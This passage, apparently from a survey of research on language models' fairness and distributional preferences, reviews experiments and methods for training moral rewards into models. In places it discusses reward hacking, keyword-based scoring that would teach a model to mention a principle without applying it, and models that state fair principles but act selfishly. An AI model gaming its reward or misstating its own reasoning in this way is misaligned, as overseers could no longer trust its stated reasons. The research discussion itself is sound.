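In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compared models directly with 150 people. Each person answered ten questions about dividing ten items among four pirates, and each model answered every person's questions in the same order. Some questions asked whether a pirate's share was acceptable, and others whether the pirate would like to swap with another. In one example, a pirate values their own share at $73 and the whole treasure at $236. The share is worth more than a quarter of the total ($59), but the pirate might still prefer someone else's share, depending on how the rest is divided.

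The seven main models gave the same answer as the matched person 55 to 67 percent of the time. Phi-4, one of the smallest, agreed most often, while GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest, agreed 61 percent of the time. Agreement was highest for very small and very large shares, where people also agreed with one another.

The models were mostly stricter than people. Nearly all of them usually accepted envy-free divisions, but they accepted weaker guarantees, such as envy-freeness up to one good, less often than people did. Han and colleagues point out that this strictness is a drawback, because an exactly fair division of indivisible goods often does not exist. A model negotiating for someone might turn down a share that the person would have taken.

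When a swap would benefit both pirates, every model took it in more than 80 percent of cases, while people did so in fewer than half. Han and colleagues connect this with a stronger concern for efficiency, but a selfish agent would also accept these swaps. Swaps that benefit the other pirate but leave the chooser worse off are more informative. A substantial fraction of people made such swaps, while most models never did. Phi-4 and two Gemini models were also more likely than people to make swaps that benefited only themselves.

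How the models reasoned depended strongly on the question they were asked. Han and colleagues had another model label the written reasoning of three of the models. A model shown only its own share usually checked whether that share was at least a quarter of the total. When it was shown everyone's shares and had to say whether its own was acceptable, it often checked for envy, particularly if it was also given the others' valuations. When it could swap shares, it mostly considered its own gain. If a division was envy-free, though, the models noted the absence of envy whatever the question.

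Han and colleagues argue that this is more than sensitivity to phrasing, since accepting a share and trading it are different decisions, and they found much the same pattern when the pirates became siblings, competitors or refugees. People's answers also depend on the question. They found 73 percent of shares acceptable when asked directly, but declined to swap only 31 percent of the time. The figures for GPT-5.6 Terra were 30 and 26 percent, so by this measure it was more consistent than the people. Replacing "acceptable" with "fair" did lower the models' acceptance rates, though less for the advanced reasoning models.

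Han and colleagues also tried to bring two models closer to people by fine-tuning them, or training them further, on the human answers. They used LoRA, which leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small set of added weights. Phi-4 improved on the questions about acceptability, but only by giving the most common human answer, without getting better at telling fair shares from unfair ones. If three in four people accept a share, a model that always answers yes matches 75 percent of their answers and never matches the rest. The other model, Gemma 3, lost more than 40 percent of its accuracy on the questions about swapping. Han and colleagues attribute the result to the small amount of data and do not generalize it to all fine-tuning.

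### Disguised games and irrelevant options

Cook and colleagues disguised the dictator game as a currency trade. A trader with $100,000 in currency can offer it to a buyer at a discount. If the buyer accepts, the trader loses the discount, and if the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the full price. The payoffs are the same as in the original game, but the models moved towards offering no discount, and both Llama 4 models never offered one.

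The currency story changes who owns the money as well as the wording, so its effect is weaker evidence that the models follow the wording than it seems. The trader owns the currency, whereas nobody has earned the money in the dictator game, and few people think that fairness entitles a buyer to a discount. Anyone who takes entitlement seriously could share in the dictator game but not in the currency trade. A better test would change the setting and keep the ownership the same. For this reason, the shift from 29 to 51 percent in Mistral's offers is better evidence of instability than the much larger effect of the currency story.

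Cook and colleagues also changed the models' answers without changing the question. They ran each model on pairs of prompts that differed in a few words, such as "a rationally optimizing agent" and "a fair and equitable agent", and recorded the difference in its internal activity. They then added a multiple of this difference to the activity while the model answered. Although the prompts all came from the currency story, the resulting control vector also moved offers in the ordinary dictator game, towards zero in one direction and towards half in the other. Even Gemma 3 moved towards equal offers when they applied the vector at extreme strength. The answers to the two stories therefore seem to depend on something shared inside the model, which would be surprising if each wording simply triggered its own memorized answer.

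Asking a model to play a particular person had less effect. Cook and colleagues used 60 fictional characters, each with a job, an age and a home town. The choice of character accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6 percent in each of the other models' offers. A Mistral model playing an accountant still offered 45 percent, but explained the offer in an accountant's terms.

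The most systematic consistency tests concern investments, not distributions. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between assets with different returns and risks. The models did very well on three tests. They preferred assets that were better in both respects, responded smoothly to small changes and did not rank options in circles. They did worse on two others. Moving an option to a different place in the list could change how strongly a model favoured it, and so could adding a third asset that was plainly worse than one already there. (The remaining test checked whether the model named one of the listed options at all.)

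The last problem can also arise with allocations. Suppose a model is choosing between allocation 2, (8, 6, 3), and allocation 3, (5, 5, 4). Adding allocation 4, (3, 3, 3), should not affect its choice, because allocation 3 gives everyone more. If distributional preferences behave like the preferences that Buchanan and Foster measured, the addition would rarely reverse a clear preference but could change the choice of a model that was close to indifferent.

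### Separating preferences from mistakes

A model may also choose an option it does not prefer because it plans badly or answers partly at random. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate preferences and mistakes together. The preference part is

U = { m·[(1 − a)·X + a·Y] − q·|X − Y| + v·E } / 10,

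where X is the model's own total payoff, Y is its partner's and E is the effect on the environment. The weights m, q and v say how much payoffs, inequality and the environment matter, and their sizes add up to 1. A negative q means that the model likes inequality. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the partner's share of the weight on payoffs.

For example, suppose that each token a player puts into a common fund returns 0.4 to that player and 0.8 to the partner. The player loses 0.6 on each token, so if only payoffs matter, contributing is worthwhile when a is above 0.43. A model with a = 0.5 should contribute all ten tokens, and one with a = 0 should contribute none.

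The second part allows for imperfect choice. A model picks an action with a probability proportional to e^(c·Q), where Q is the action's expected utility and c measures how precisely the model follows its preferences. In the example, contributing ten tokens instead of none raises utility by 0.1 when a = 0.5. With c = 20 the model is then about seven times as likely to contribute everything as to contribute nothing, and with c = 0 the two are equally likely. The full rule for the eleven possible contributions is

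P(action) = (1 − ε)·[ (1 − ω)·P_far + ω·P_near ] + ε/11.

Here P_far comes from planning to the end of the game, and P_near from looking only at the current round. The parameter ω is the chance of looking only at the current round, and ε is the chance of choosing at random. The rule also allows for giving later rounds less weight and for a habit of repeating the last move. Without these terms, a model that contributes little because it is short-sighted would seem not to care about its partner.

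Abels and colleagues applied this to Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8, three models with about 30 billion parameters each. The models answered 15 standard kinds of question about dividing money and protecting the environment. They also played three social dilemmas with a partner whose strategy the prompt disclosed. In the first, players contributed to a common fund; in the second, they tried to prevent a shared loss; and in the third, they drew on a resource that could collapse.

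In the standard questions, all three models gave their partner's payoff about as much weight as their own. In the games, they gave it close to zero weight, and they also gave less weight to the environment. Inequality had almost no weight in either setting. So with only payoffs at stake, the models were close to maximizing the total when answering questions but close to selfish when playing.

Poor planning does not explain the change, because even in the last round of a game, when there is nothing left to plan, the models earned more for themselves than would be expected from their answers to the questions. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, report a similar dependence on the task. Their agents played selfishly when told to consider only the current round and cooperated when the prompt recommended cooperation.

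Abels and colleagues also told the models what to value, using 24 descriptions that ranged from pure selfishness to a liking for inequality. The estimated weights matched the instructions fairly closely, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 in the games and 0.83 in the questions. Models told to care only about equality had an average inequality weight of 0.98 in the games, so the method can detect inequality aversion. This makes it more believable that these models have almost none by default. The match was looser in other cases, such as the game with the collapsing resource, where models told to care only about the environment gave it a weight of just 0.42.

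Preferences also showed some stability across the games. Abels and colleagues fitted weights and error rates in one game and used them, unchanged, to predict choices in another. These predictions were usually at least as accurate as predictions that assumed the model followed its instructions perfectly. However, each game and each description had only one wording, so we don't know how well the results would hold with different wording.

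The evidence favours something between a settled moral view and mere imitation. Within one kind of task, a model's choices are often regular enough for a single formula to predict them. The formula changes when the model goes from answering questions to playing a game, or from advising to acting, even if the payoffs are the same. A model's general statements about fairness are therefore weak evidence of how it will divide resources at work, and testing it on that work is a better guide.

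### Why the studies disagree about inequality

Cook and colleagues found strong inequality aversion in most of their models, and Abels and colleagues found almost none in theirs. Part of the explanation is that the dictator game has a fixed total. Suppose a model values its own payoff and its partner's equally and has a very slight dislike of inequality, so that

U = ½·X + ½·Y − 0.01·|X − Y|.

When the model divides 10 units, every division has the same total, so its slight dislike of inequality makes it always choose (5, 5). Between (8, 8) and (12, 6), it chooses (12, 6), which scores 8.94 against 8. It would therefore look like a strict egalitarian in the dictator game and a utilitarian wherever the total can vary. The Fehr-Schmidt function cannot distinguish these motives for a player who is ahead, because a guilt weight of one half is equivalent to counting both payoffs equally.

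The model's own stake also matters. In Hosseini and Khanna's study, people gave much the same answers whether or not they were among the recipients, but the models' answers changed, sometimes in their own favour and sometimes against it. Han and colleagues' models always had a stake, so their strictness could reflect either a preference for fairness or self-interest. Cookson and colleagues' models had no stake, so self-interest cannot explain their low scores on envy.

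Differences between the models probably also account for some of the disagreement. Cook and colleagues suggest that size is one reason Llama 4 Scout shared much more than the larger Maverick. The smaller Llama model also offered more than the larger one in Araujo and Uhlig's study. But the models in each pair also differ in design or training, and no study here varies size alone. Gemma 3 offered nothing, although it was larger than most of the models that shared. Hosseini and Khanna tested models from 2024, as did Cookson and colleagues, and newer models may behave differently.

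### An experiment that could settle it

The most useful change to the dictator game would be to vary what a gift is worth to the recipient, as Andreoni and Miller did with students. Suppose a model has 12 units, and the other player receives r units for each one the model gives up. Each unit given then narrows the model's lead by 1 + r, so a model with the Fehr-Schmidt function shares only if its guilt weight is above 1/(1 + r).

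| r | Selfish choice | Greatest total | Equal payoffs | Guilt weight needed to share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (12, 0) | (0, 24) | (8, 8) | 0.33 |
| 1 | (12, 0) | any division | (6, 6) | 0.50 |
| ½ | (12, 0) | (12, 0) | (4, 4) | 0.67 |
| 0 | (12, 0) | (12, 0) | (0, 0) | 1.00 |

Cook and colleagues' game, in the second row, separates the motives least. In the last row, giving up a unit only destroys it. If the published guilt weights of 1.48 for Phi 4 and 3.68 for OLMo 2 are right, both models should usually destroy everything they have there.

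The same model should make these choices as the player who is ahead, as the other player and as an outsider with no stake. It should choose from a menu in some trials and propose its own division in others. The experimenters should also vary the names, order and setting, but not who owns or needs what. Testing models of several sizes with the same training would show whether size matters. By repeating each question many times, the experimenters could fit Abels and colleagues' formula, which has separate terms for preferences and mistakes. They could then use the fitted formula to predict the model's choices in games it had not yet played.

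If one set of weights predicts all of these choices, the model has a stable distributional preference. If the weights depend on the model's position but stay the same however the choices are worded, the preference is personal. If the weights change with the wording, the model has no stable preference.

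## How to train a preference for a fair distribution

If an agent has no stable preference between distributions, or has the wrong one, a designer can try to train the right one into it. The designer can express a principle as a reward and let the agent learn by trial and error, or calculate what the principle recommends in many cases and train the agent to imitate those answers. The designer can also reward the agent for reasoning in terms of the principle, or have it infer a principle from what people do and prefer.

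| Route | What the designer supplies | What the agent learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Written reward | A formula for payoffs or actions | Trial and error |
| Solved examples | A utility function and its best answers | Imitation |
| Rewarded reasoning | Dilemmas with labelled answers, and a scoring rule for the text | Scores for its own written answers |
| Learning from people | Demonstrators or raters | Demonstrations and comparisons |

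*Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) places methods for giving agents moral preferences on a scale from hand-written rules to values inferred entirely from behaviour. Written rules are easy to inspect, but they can contradict one another or miss something people care about. Inferred values can capture preferences that nobody wrote down, but they require a lot of data. Learning agents may also score well on a flawed reward without doing what the designer wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. Tennant and colleagues favour a mixture, in which people write the principle and the agent learns how to act on it.

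### Moral rewards in social dilemmas

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built five agents of this kind. Two agents played a social dilemma 10,000 times, and each could see only what both had done in the previous round. A moral agent learned from one of the following rewards instead of its payoff. Here x is the agent's own payoff and y is its partner's.

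- Utilitarian: x + y.
- Deontological: −5 for defecting against a partner who cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise 0.
- Equality: 1 − |x − y|/(x + y).
- Kindness: 5 for cooperating, whatever the partner does, and otherwise 0.
- Mixed: the average of the equality reward and a kindness reward scaled down to 1.

In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation paid 3 each and mutual defection 2 each, while a lone defector got 4 and the cooperator 1. All the moral agents except the equality agent learned to cooperate with one another every time. They also always cooperated with a selfish agent, which exploited them every time. The utilitarian agent did so because its reward is the total payoff, and cooperating with a defector gives a total of 5 (1 for itself and 4 for the defector), while defecting gives 4. The deontological agent had no such reason to cooperate, because its reward is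 the same whether it cooperates with a defector or defects.

The equality agent gets the maximum reward of 1 whether both players receive 3 or both receive 2. Two equality agents levelled down to mutual defection in half of the runs. They did so 40 percent of the time even in the volunteer's dilemma, where mutual defection gives each player 1 and mutual cooperation gives each 4. The equality agent also exploited cooperative partners in 15 to 20 percent of the prisoner's dilemma runs, so it produced less equality than agents whose rewards did not measure equality.

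Tennant and colleagues attribute the defections to unfinished learning, and the agent did slowly become cooperative with longer training. But the formula gives (2, 2) and (3, 3) the same score, and more training can't change that. Adding kindness with equal weight stopped the defections but left the agent as easy to exploit as the purely kind one.

### The same rewards in a language model

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used similar rewards to fine-tune Gemma 2, a small language model with two billion parameters. The prompt showed a payoff table and the last round's moves. They labelled the choices "action1" and "action2" so that the model could not simply reproduce what people write about the prisoner's dilemma. The deontological penalty was now 3, and the penalty for any answer other than the two permitted ones was 6.

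The model's opponent in training copied the model's previous move. Rewarded for its own payoff, the model learned to defect. With the deontological reward it almost never defected against a cooperator, and with the utilitarian reward it settled into mutual cooperation. A fourth version, which combined its own payoff with the deontological penalty, defected about half the time but still avoided defecting against cooperators. Moral rewards could also partly undo selfish training. After 500 episodes of learning to defect and 500 of moral training, models played much like the purely moral ones when tested.

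The tests used four other games, with new names for the actions and an opponent that moved at random. The deontological rule carried over well. The utilitarian model cooperated almost every time, whatever the payoffs, even in a game where the highest total required defecting. Tennant and colleagues suggest that it learned a bias towards cooperation because cooperation always gave the highest total in training. Training on allocations could cause a similar problem. If the most equal allocation always has the highest total too, nobody can tell whether the agent has learned to prefer equality or a high total.

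The model had also learned to respond to the names of the actions, and its behaviour changed when the researchers swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2". It tended to repeat its trained pattern in prompts that used those names without any payoff table. The training therefore carried over too little when the payoffs changed, and it wrongly affected prompts that shared only the action names.

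Training on other games may generalize better. *Pedagogical Games* reports that fine-tuning on purely numerical games, with no moral language, reduced harmful actions by up to 35 percent in unrelated interactive environments. This happened only with repeated public goods games, in which a group contributes to a common fund, and not with two-player games of reciprocity. The difficulty of the games also had to match the model's ability. The prisoner's dilemma, the standard training game in this field, is a two-player game, so it may be a poor choice if the aim is for fairness to carry over to other settings.

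Exploitation has a separate remedy, which changes how the agent learns and leaves its reward alone. According to *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, ordinary reinforcement learning on their own payoffs turns initially cooperative models greedy. The alternative it tests, Advantage Alignment, adds a term to the training signal. Let A_1(t) be how much better agent 1 did at step t than it could have expected, and A_2(t) the same for its partner. Agent 1 then learns from

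A_1(t) + βγ·A_2(t)·[ sum of γ^(t−k)·A_1(k) over earlier steps k ],

where γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the new term. If agent 1 has recently done better than expected, the term reinforces actions that help the partner. If it has done worse, the term reinforces actions that hurt the partner. Models trained this way earned high totals together and resisted greedy opponents. What they learned is reciprocity, though. How little C has, or how much C needs, does not appear in the formula.

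### A utility function turned into examples

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, train by imitation. They wrote down two utility functions, solved a few hundred games for each, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the solutions. One function describes a selfish player. The other describes *homo moralis*, a figure from the work of the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull, who asks what would follow if everyone acted alike:

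V = (1 − k)·(own payoff, given what the others will probably do) + k·(own payoff if the others did the same).

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a *homo moralis* agent that expects its partner to cooperate values cooperating at 3 and defecting at 5·(1 − k) + 1·k, or 5 − 4k. It therefore cooperates once k reaches 0.5. If it expects its partner to defect, it values cooperating at 3k and defecting at 1, so it cooperates once k reaches one third. At k = 0.4, it would cooperate with a defector and defect against a cooperator, which is the reverse of reciprocity.

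*Homo moralis* values ways of acting rather than distributions, and its formula doesn't include the partner's payoff. Suppose a proposer can split 100 points equally or keep 80, and a refusal leaves each player with 10. If each player is equally likely to be the proposer, and both always propose to keep 80 and accept 20 when offered it, each averages 50 points, the same as with equal splits. The moral part of the formula therefore gives both splits the same value, while the selfish part gives keeping 80 a higher value. As Lu and colleagues note, *homo moralis* proposes the unequal split and accepts any offer.

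Each of the two agents learned from 400 prisoner's dilemmas in which the second player sees the first player's move. The payoffs were random numbers between 0 and 100, and the moral agent's k was 0.5. Every example included the step-by-step calculation and the answer. For four-fifths of the examples, Lu and colleagues kept only problems where other types, such as altruists and inequity-averse players, would have chosen differently. This is a sensible precaution against the ambiguity that misled the utilitarian Gemma model.

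They then tested the agents on the same kind of dilemma and on two other games. In the trust game, one player can invest money with another, who may return part of the proceeds or keep everything. The last column comes from an earlier experiment with people.

| Choice | GPT-4o | Selfish agent | Moral agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates when moving first | 97% | 100% | 98% | 30% |
| Answers cooperation with cooperation | 98% | 0% | 89% | 31% |
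| Returns money in the trust game | 95% | 55% | 88% | 33% |
| Proposes an equal split | 96% | 100% | 100% | 51% |
| Accepts an unequal offer | 92% | 56% | 49% | 91% |

The moral agent's averages in the dilemma were close to the original model's, but its choices depended more on the payoffs. In one variant, each player got 45 if both cooperated, while a player who defected against a cooperator got 90 and left the other with 10. Two players who both exploit a cooperative first mover would average 50, which is more than 45, so *homo moralis* should defect after the first mover cooperates. The moral agent answered cooperation with cooperation 32 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the original GPT-4o.

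The preferences carried over poorly to the other games. Accepting the worst unequal offer gave the responder 15 points, and refusing it gave 10. A selfish player and *homo moralis* should both accept, but the selfish agent never did and the moral agent did 2 percent of the time. A selfish player should also never return money in the trust game. Even in the dilemma it trained on, the selfish agent always cooperated as first mover, although defecting would have earned it more according to its stated expectations. Lu and colleagues suspect the cause was their selection of examples, which included many problems where cooperating first was the best move.

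They also fitted a formula that combines k with the envy and guilt weights of inequity aversion. The estimate of k was 0.41 for the moral agent, 0.17 for the selfish agent and 0.05 for the original model. The training examples assumed no guilt, but the estimated guilt weight fell only from 0.61 to 0.44 in the moral agent and 0.22 in the selfish one. As far as this formula describes them, the agents kept part of their original preference.

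Lu and colleagues next had pairs of agents set prices as competing sellers, in three runs of 300 rounds for each prompt. Each unit cost 1 to make. Two selfish sellers who consider only a single round would charge 1.47, and a monopolist would charge 1.93. When the prompt stressed long-run profit, all pairs charged more than 1.47. The original model charged the most and the moral agents charged the least. When the prompt stressed competition, the selfish agents' prices scattered around 1.47 and the moral agents often charged slightly less.

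Lu and colleagues' formula implies that moral preferences should raise prices, though they suggest these preferences may make pricing more competitive. By their demand equation, each seller earns about 22 per round if both charge 1.47 and about 34 if both charge 1.93, so a seller who asks what would happen if the other did the same should charge more than a selfish seller. Buyers would welcome the agents' lower prices, but those prices did not come from the utility function that produced the agents' training examples.

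### Rewarding the reasoning

A model that imitates answers might memorize them without learning the principle. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) tried to avoid this by scoring the reasoning along with the choice. They used dilemmas on which human annotators had disagreed, such as whether to kill a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. They had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, reason through each dilemma as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist, and treated its conclusions as the correct answers.

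A separate copy of Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, was trained for each of the three theories. An answer earned 3 points for choosing the option that the theory supports and lost 1 for choosing the other. If the choice was unclear, it lost 3. It also earned 0.3 points for each word it used from a list associated with the theory, up to 2 points in total. Training used 119 dilemmas in which the theories supported different options, and testing used 50 others. The test prompt didn't mention any theory.

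An and Du measured success with three alignment scores, one per theory, that add up to 1. Utilitarian training raised the utilitarian score from 0.207 to 0.964. Deontological training raised the deontological score from 0.207 to 0.657 halfway through, but the score then declined. Training in virtue ethics never raised the virtue ethics score above its starting value of 0.586.

These scores measure a shift towards one theory relative to the others, not the share of correct answers. They are also the best scores from any point in training, chosen using the test dilemmas, so they overstate how well the method works. Even so, the utilitarian gain is large for so few examples, and the new dilemmas differed more from the training cases than one matrix game does from another. These results don't show whether the method would work for distributions.

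The points for vocabulary are the weak part of the scoring. An and Du capped them so that keywords could not make up for a wrong choice. A right choice with no keywords earns 3 points, while a wrong choice with every keyword earns 1. But the training algorithm samples four answers to each dilemma and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When all four contain the same choice, their scores differ only in the points for keywords, so the model learns to use those words more often. If a model trained this way for maximin picks allocation 3 and mentions "the worst-off", the phrase is not evidence that it compared the lowest shares.

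### Learning the principle from people

All of these methods need someone to choose and state a principle first. *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment* describes written rewards as transparent and cheap but too simple and inflexible, and proposes combining them with reward models learned from people. The learned part needs care, since one model fine-tuned on people's fairness judgments learned only to repeat the most common answer.

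Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, combine two kinds of human evidence. They start with inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain a demonstrator's behaviour, and obtain one reward per demonstrator. They then ask a judge to compare pairs of the agent's own runs and estimate how much weight each reward should get. If r_i lists the rewards that run i earns and w lists the weights, the judge prefers run i to run j with probability

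P(i over j) = e^(w·r_i) / [ e^(w·r_i) + e^(w·r_j) ].

The method tracks which weights fit the answers so far. For the next question, it searches for a pair of runs where either answer would rule out many of the remaining weights.

In a small grid world, an agent had a written reward for standing at a fire extinguisher and 50 demonstrations of someone rescuing six lost people. After 25 comparisons, it rescued 5.76 people on average and still stood at the extinguisher for 40 of 75 steps. A standard method that learns a single reward from comparisons alone rescued almost as many people after 1,000 comparisons, but stood at the extinguisher for only 12 steps. The test favored the agent, because the standard method had neither the demonstrations nor the written reward. A program answered all the comparisons, and accuracy dropped sharply when a tenth of the answers were random, which is a concern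 for any use with people.

In another test, both demonstrators had avoided breaking vases. The agent still learned to avoid breaking vases when a hostile judge always preferred the run with more broken ones. This protection depends on the demonstrators, because if none of them ever considered C, no weighting of their rewards will make the agent consider C.

A weighted sum also has trouble expressing fairness. Suppose the three rewards are the payoffs of A, B and C, and a judge's comparisons lead to weights of 1, 1 and 3. The weighted totals of allocations 1, 2 and 3 are 21, 23 and 22, so the agent picks allocation 2, which looks like concern for the worst-off. If A and C swap places, the totals become 43, 33 and 24, and the agent gives C 12 units and A only 1, because it has learned to favour C rather than whoever has least. A generalized Gini function avoids this by assigning weights according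 to each recipient's rank rather than their identity.

Feedback from many people raises the problem of whose preferences to follow. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains on the predicted reward. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) argues that a single reward model cannot represent groups with different preferences. It learns one reward per group and trains the model to maximize

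min over groups u of E[ r_u ] − β·D,

where r_u is group u's reward for an answer and D measures how far the model has moved from its original behaviour. This is maximin applied to groups of raters.

*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that the method's answers served a minority group worse as the group's share of the data shrank, which is when the group most needs protection. The group's reward model probably had too few comparisons to learn from. As a remedy, the paper proposes letting the groups' reward models share a common representation.

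Maximin requires knowing which group is worst off, but comparisons reveal only differences between a single group's rewards. The designer therefore has to fix each group's zero point by convention.

Protecting the worst-served raters also doesn't necessarily give the model a preference for fair distributions. If every group of raters likes allocation 1 best, the model will learn to recommend allocation 1, whether or not it is fair.

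### Several principles at once

A designer may be unsure which principle is right. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) choose an agent's actions by a vote among several moral theories, with more weight on the theories that the designer finds more credible. One of their methods, variance voting, puts the theories' scores on a common scale so that they can be compared. It does this by adjusting for how widely each theory's scores vary across the options.

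A simplified version can combine the total with maximin. It gives both rules equal credence, divides each rule's scores by their standard deviation and adds the results. Among allocations 1, 2 and 3, allocation 2 scores highest, with 10.7 against 10.0 for each of the others. Adding allocation 4, which neither rule would choose, makes the totals more spread out and so reduces the total's influence. Allocation 3 then scores highest, by 7.4 to 7.3.

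Ecoffet and Lehman found the same fault in a trolley problem, where the agent can switch a trolley to another track or do nothing. They added a "doomsday" action that would harm a great many people. The agent never took this action, but in many situations adding it changed the winning action from switching to doing nothing, because more of the utilitarian theory's voting power went to opposing doomsday. Another method, Nash voting, was unaffected in this example.

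*Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2025) avoids the problem of scale by ignoring the size of each change. Its PriENE agents check whether each action improved, worsened or did not change three quantities: the society's total well-being, its lowest well-being, and the sum of everyone's distances from the average. Each agent adds the mean of the three results to its ordinary reward, which represents its own interest.

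Woodgate and Ajmeri compared societies of PriENE agents with societies that each followed a single principle. The agents harvested berries in a setting like that of the RAWL·E agents, except that each agent could collect only its own colour and some colours were scarcer than others. The table gives averages over 1,000 episodes.

| Society | Gini index | Fewest berries | Total berries | Steps survived |
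|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoist | 0.43 | 2.06 | 69.1 | 95.1 |
| Utilitarian | 0.48 | 1.96 | 77.1 | 100.6 |
| Maximin | 0.42 | 2.09 | **79.5** | 106.2 |
| Egalitarian | 0.38 | **3.23** | 65.8 | 94.8 |
| PriENE | **0.37** | 2.81 | 78.6 | **106.9** |

The PriENE society was first or second on every measure in the table, though its lead over the egalitarian society in equality is tiny and these are preliminary averages. More surprisingly, the single principles achieved little on the measures they were meant to improve. Maximin agents hardly raised the minimum above the egoists' level, while egalitarian agents raised it by more than half. This may be because one agent's action rarely changes the lowest share in a group, so a maximin agent seldom gets a signal to learn from, whereas almost any gift changes the distances from the average. If so, the reward that best promotes a principle need not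 be the principle itself.

PriENE's moral term counts only the direction of change, not its size. It is favourable to the earlier move from allocation 2 to an equal split of 3.1 units each, because the move improves on two of the three principles by raising the minimum slightly and removing all inequality. Harsanyi's objection to maximin therefore applies here too, even though the total is one of the three principles.

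### Fair words without fair conduct

Language models can endorse a principle and act on something else, a failure that agents in a grid world don't have. Lu and colleagues asked their agents about self-driving cars that must either sacrifice their passengers or kill twenty pedestrians. The selfish agent rated saving the greater number 100 out of 100, whether its fellow passenger was a coworker or a relative. But it rated its willingness to buy a car programmed that way at 87.5 with the coworker and 20 with the relative. Fine-tuning had changed what the agent would choose for itself but not its moral judgment.

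Instructions can produce the same gap. Before any fine-tuning, Lu and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to be either selfish or moral. Both versions still cooperated a great deal and did not respond to payoffs as the two theories require. In an earlier study, stating a fairness condition mathematically steered some models better than the word "fair" did, so vague wording may be part of the problem.

The test has to give the agent a smaller payoff for choosing fairly. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) does this by placing language models in prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games where the move with the higher payoff is also morally wrong, such as breaking a contract. The models did not reliably choose the moral action, and more capable models were not generally better. A similar test for maximin would have a trained agent explain its principle, then choose between A's place in allocation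 1 and A's place in allocation 3, a difference of 7 units for the agent itself.
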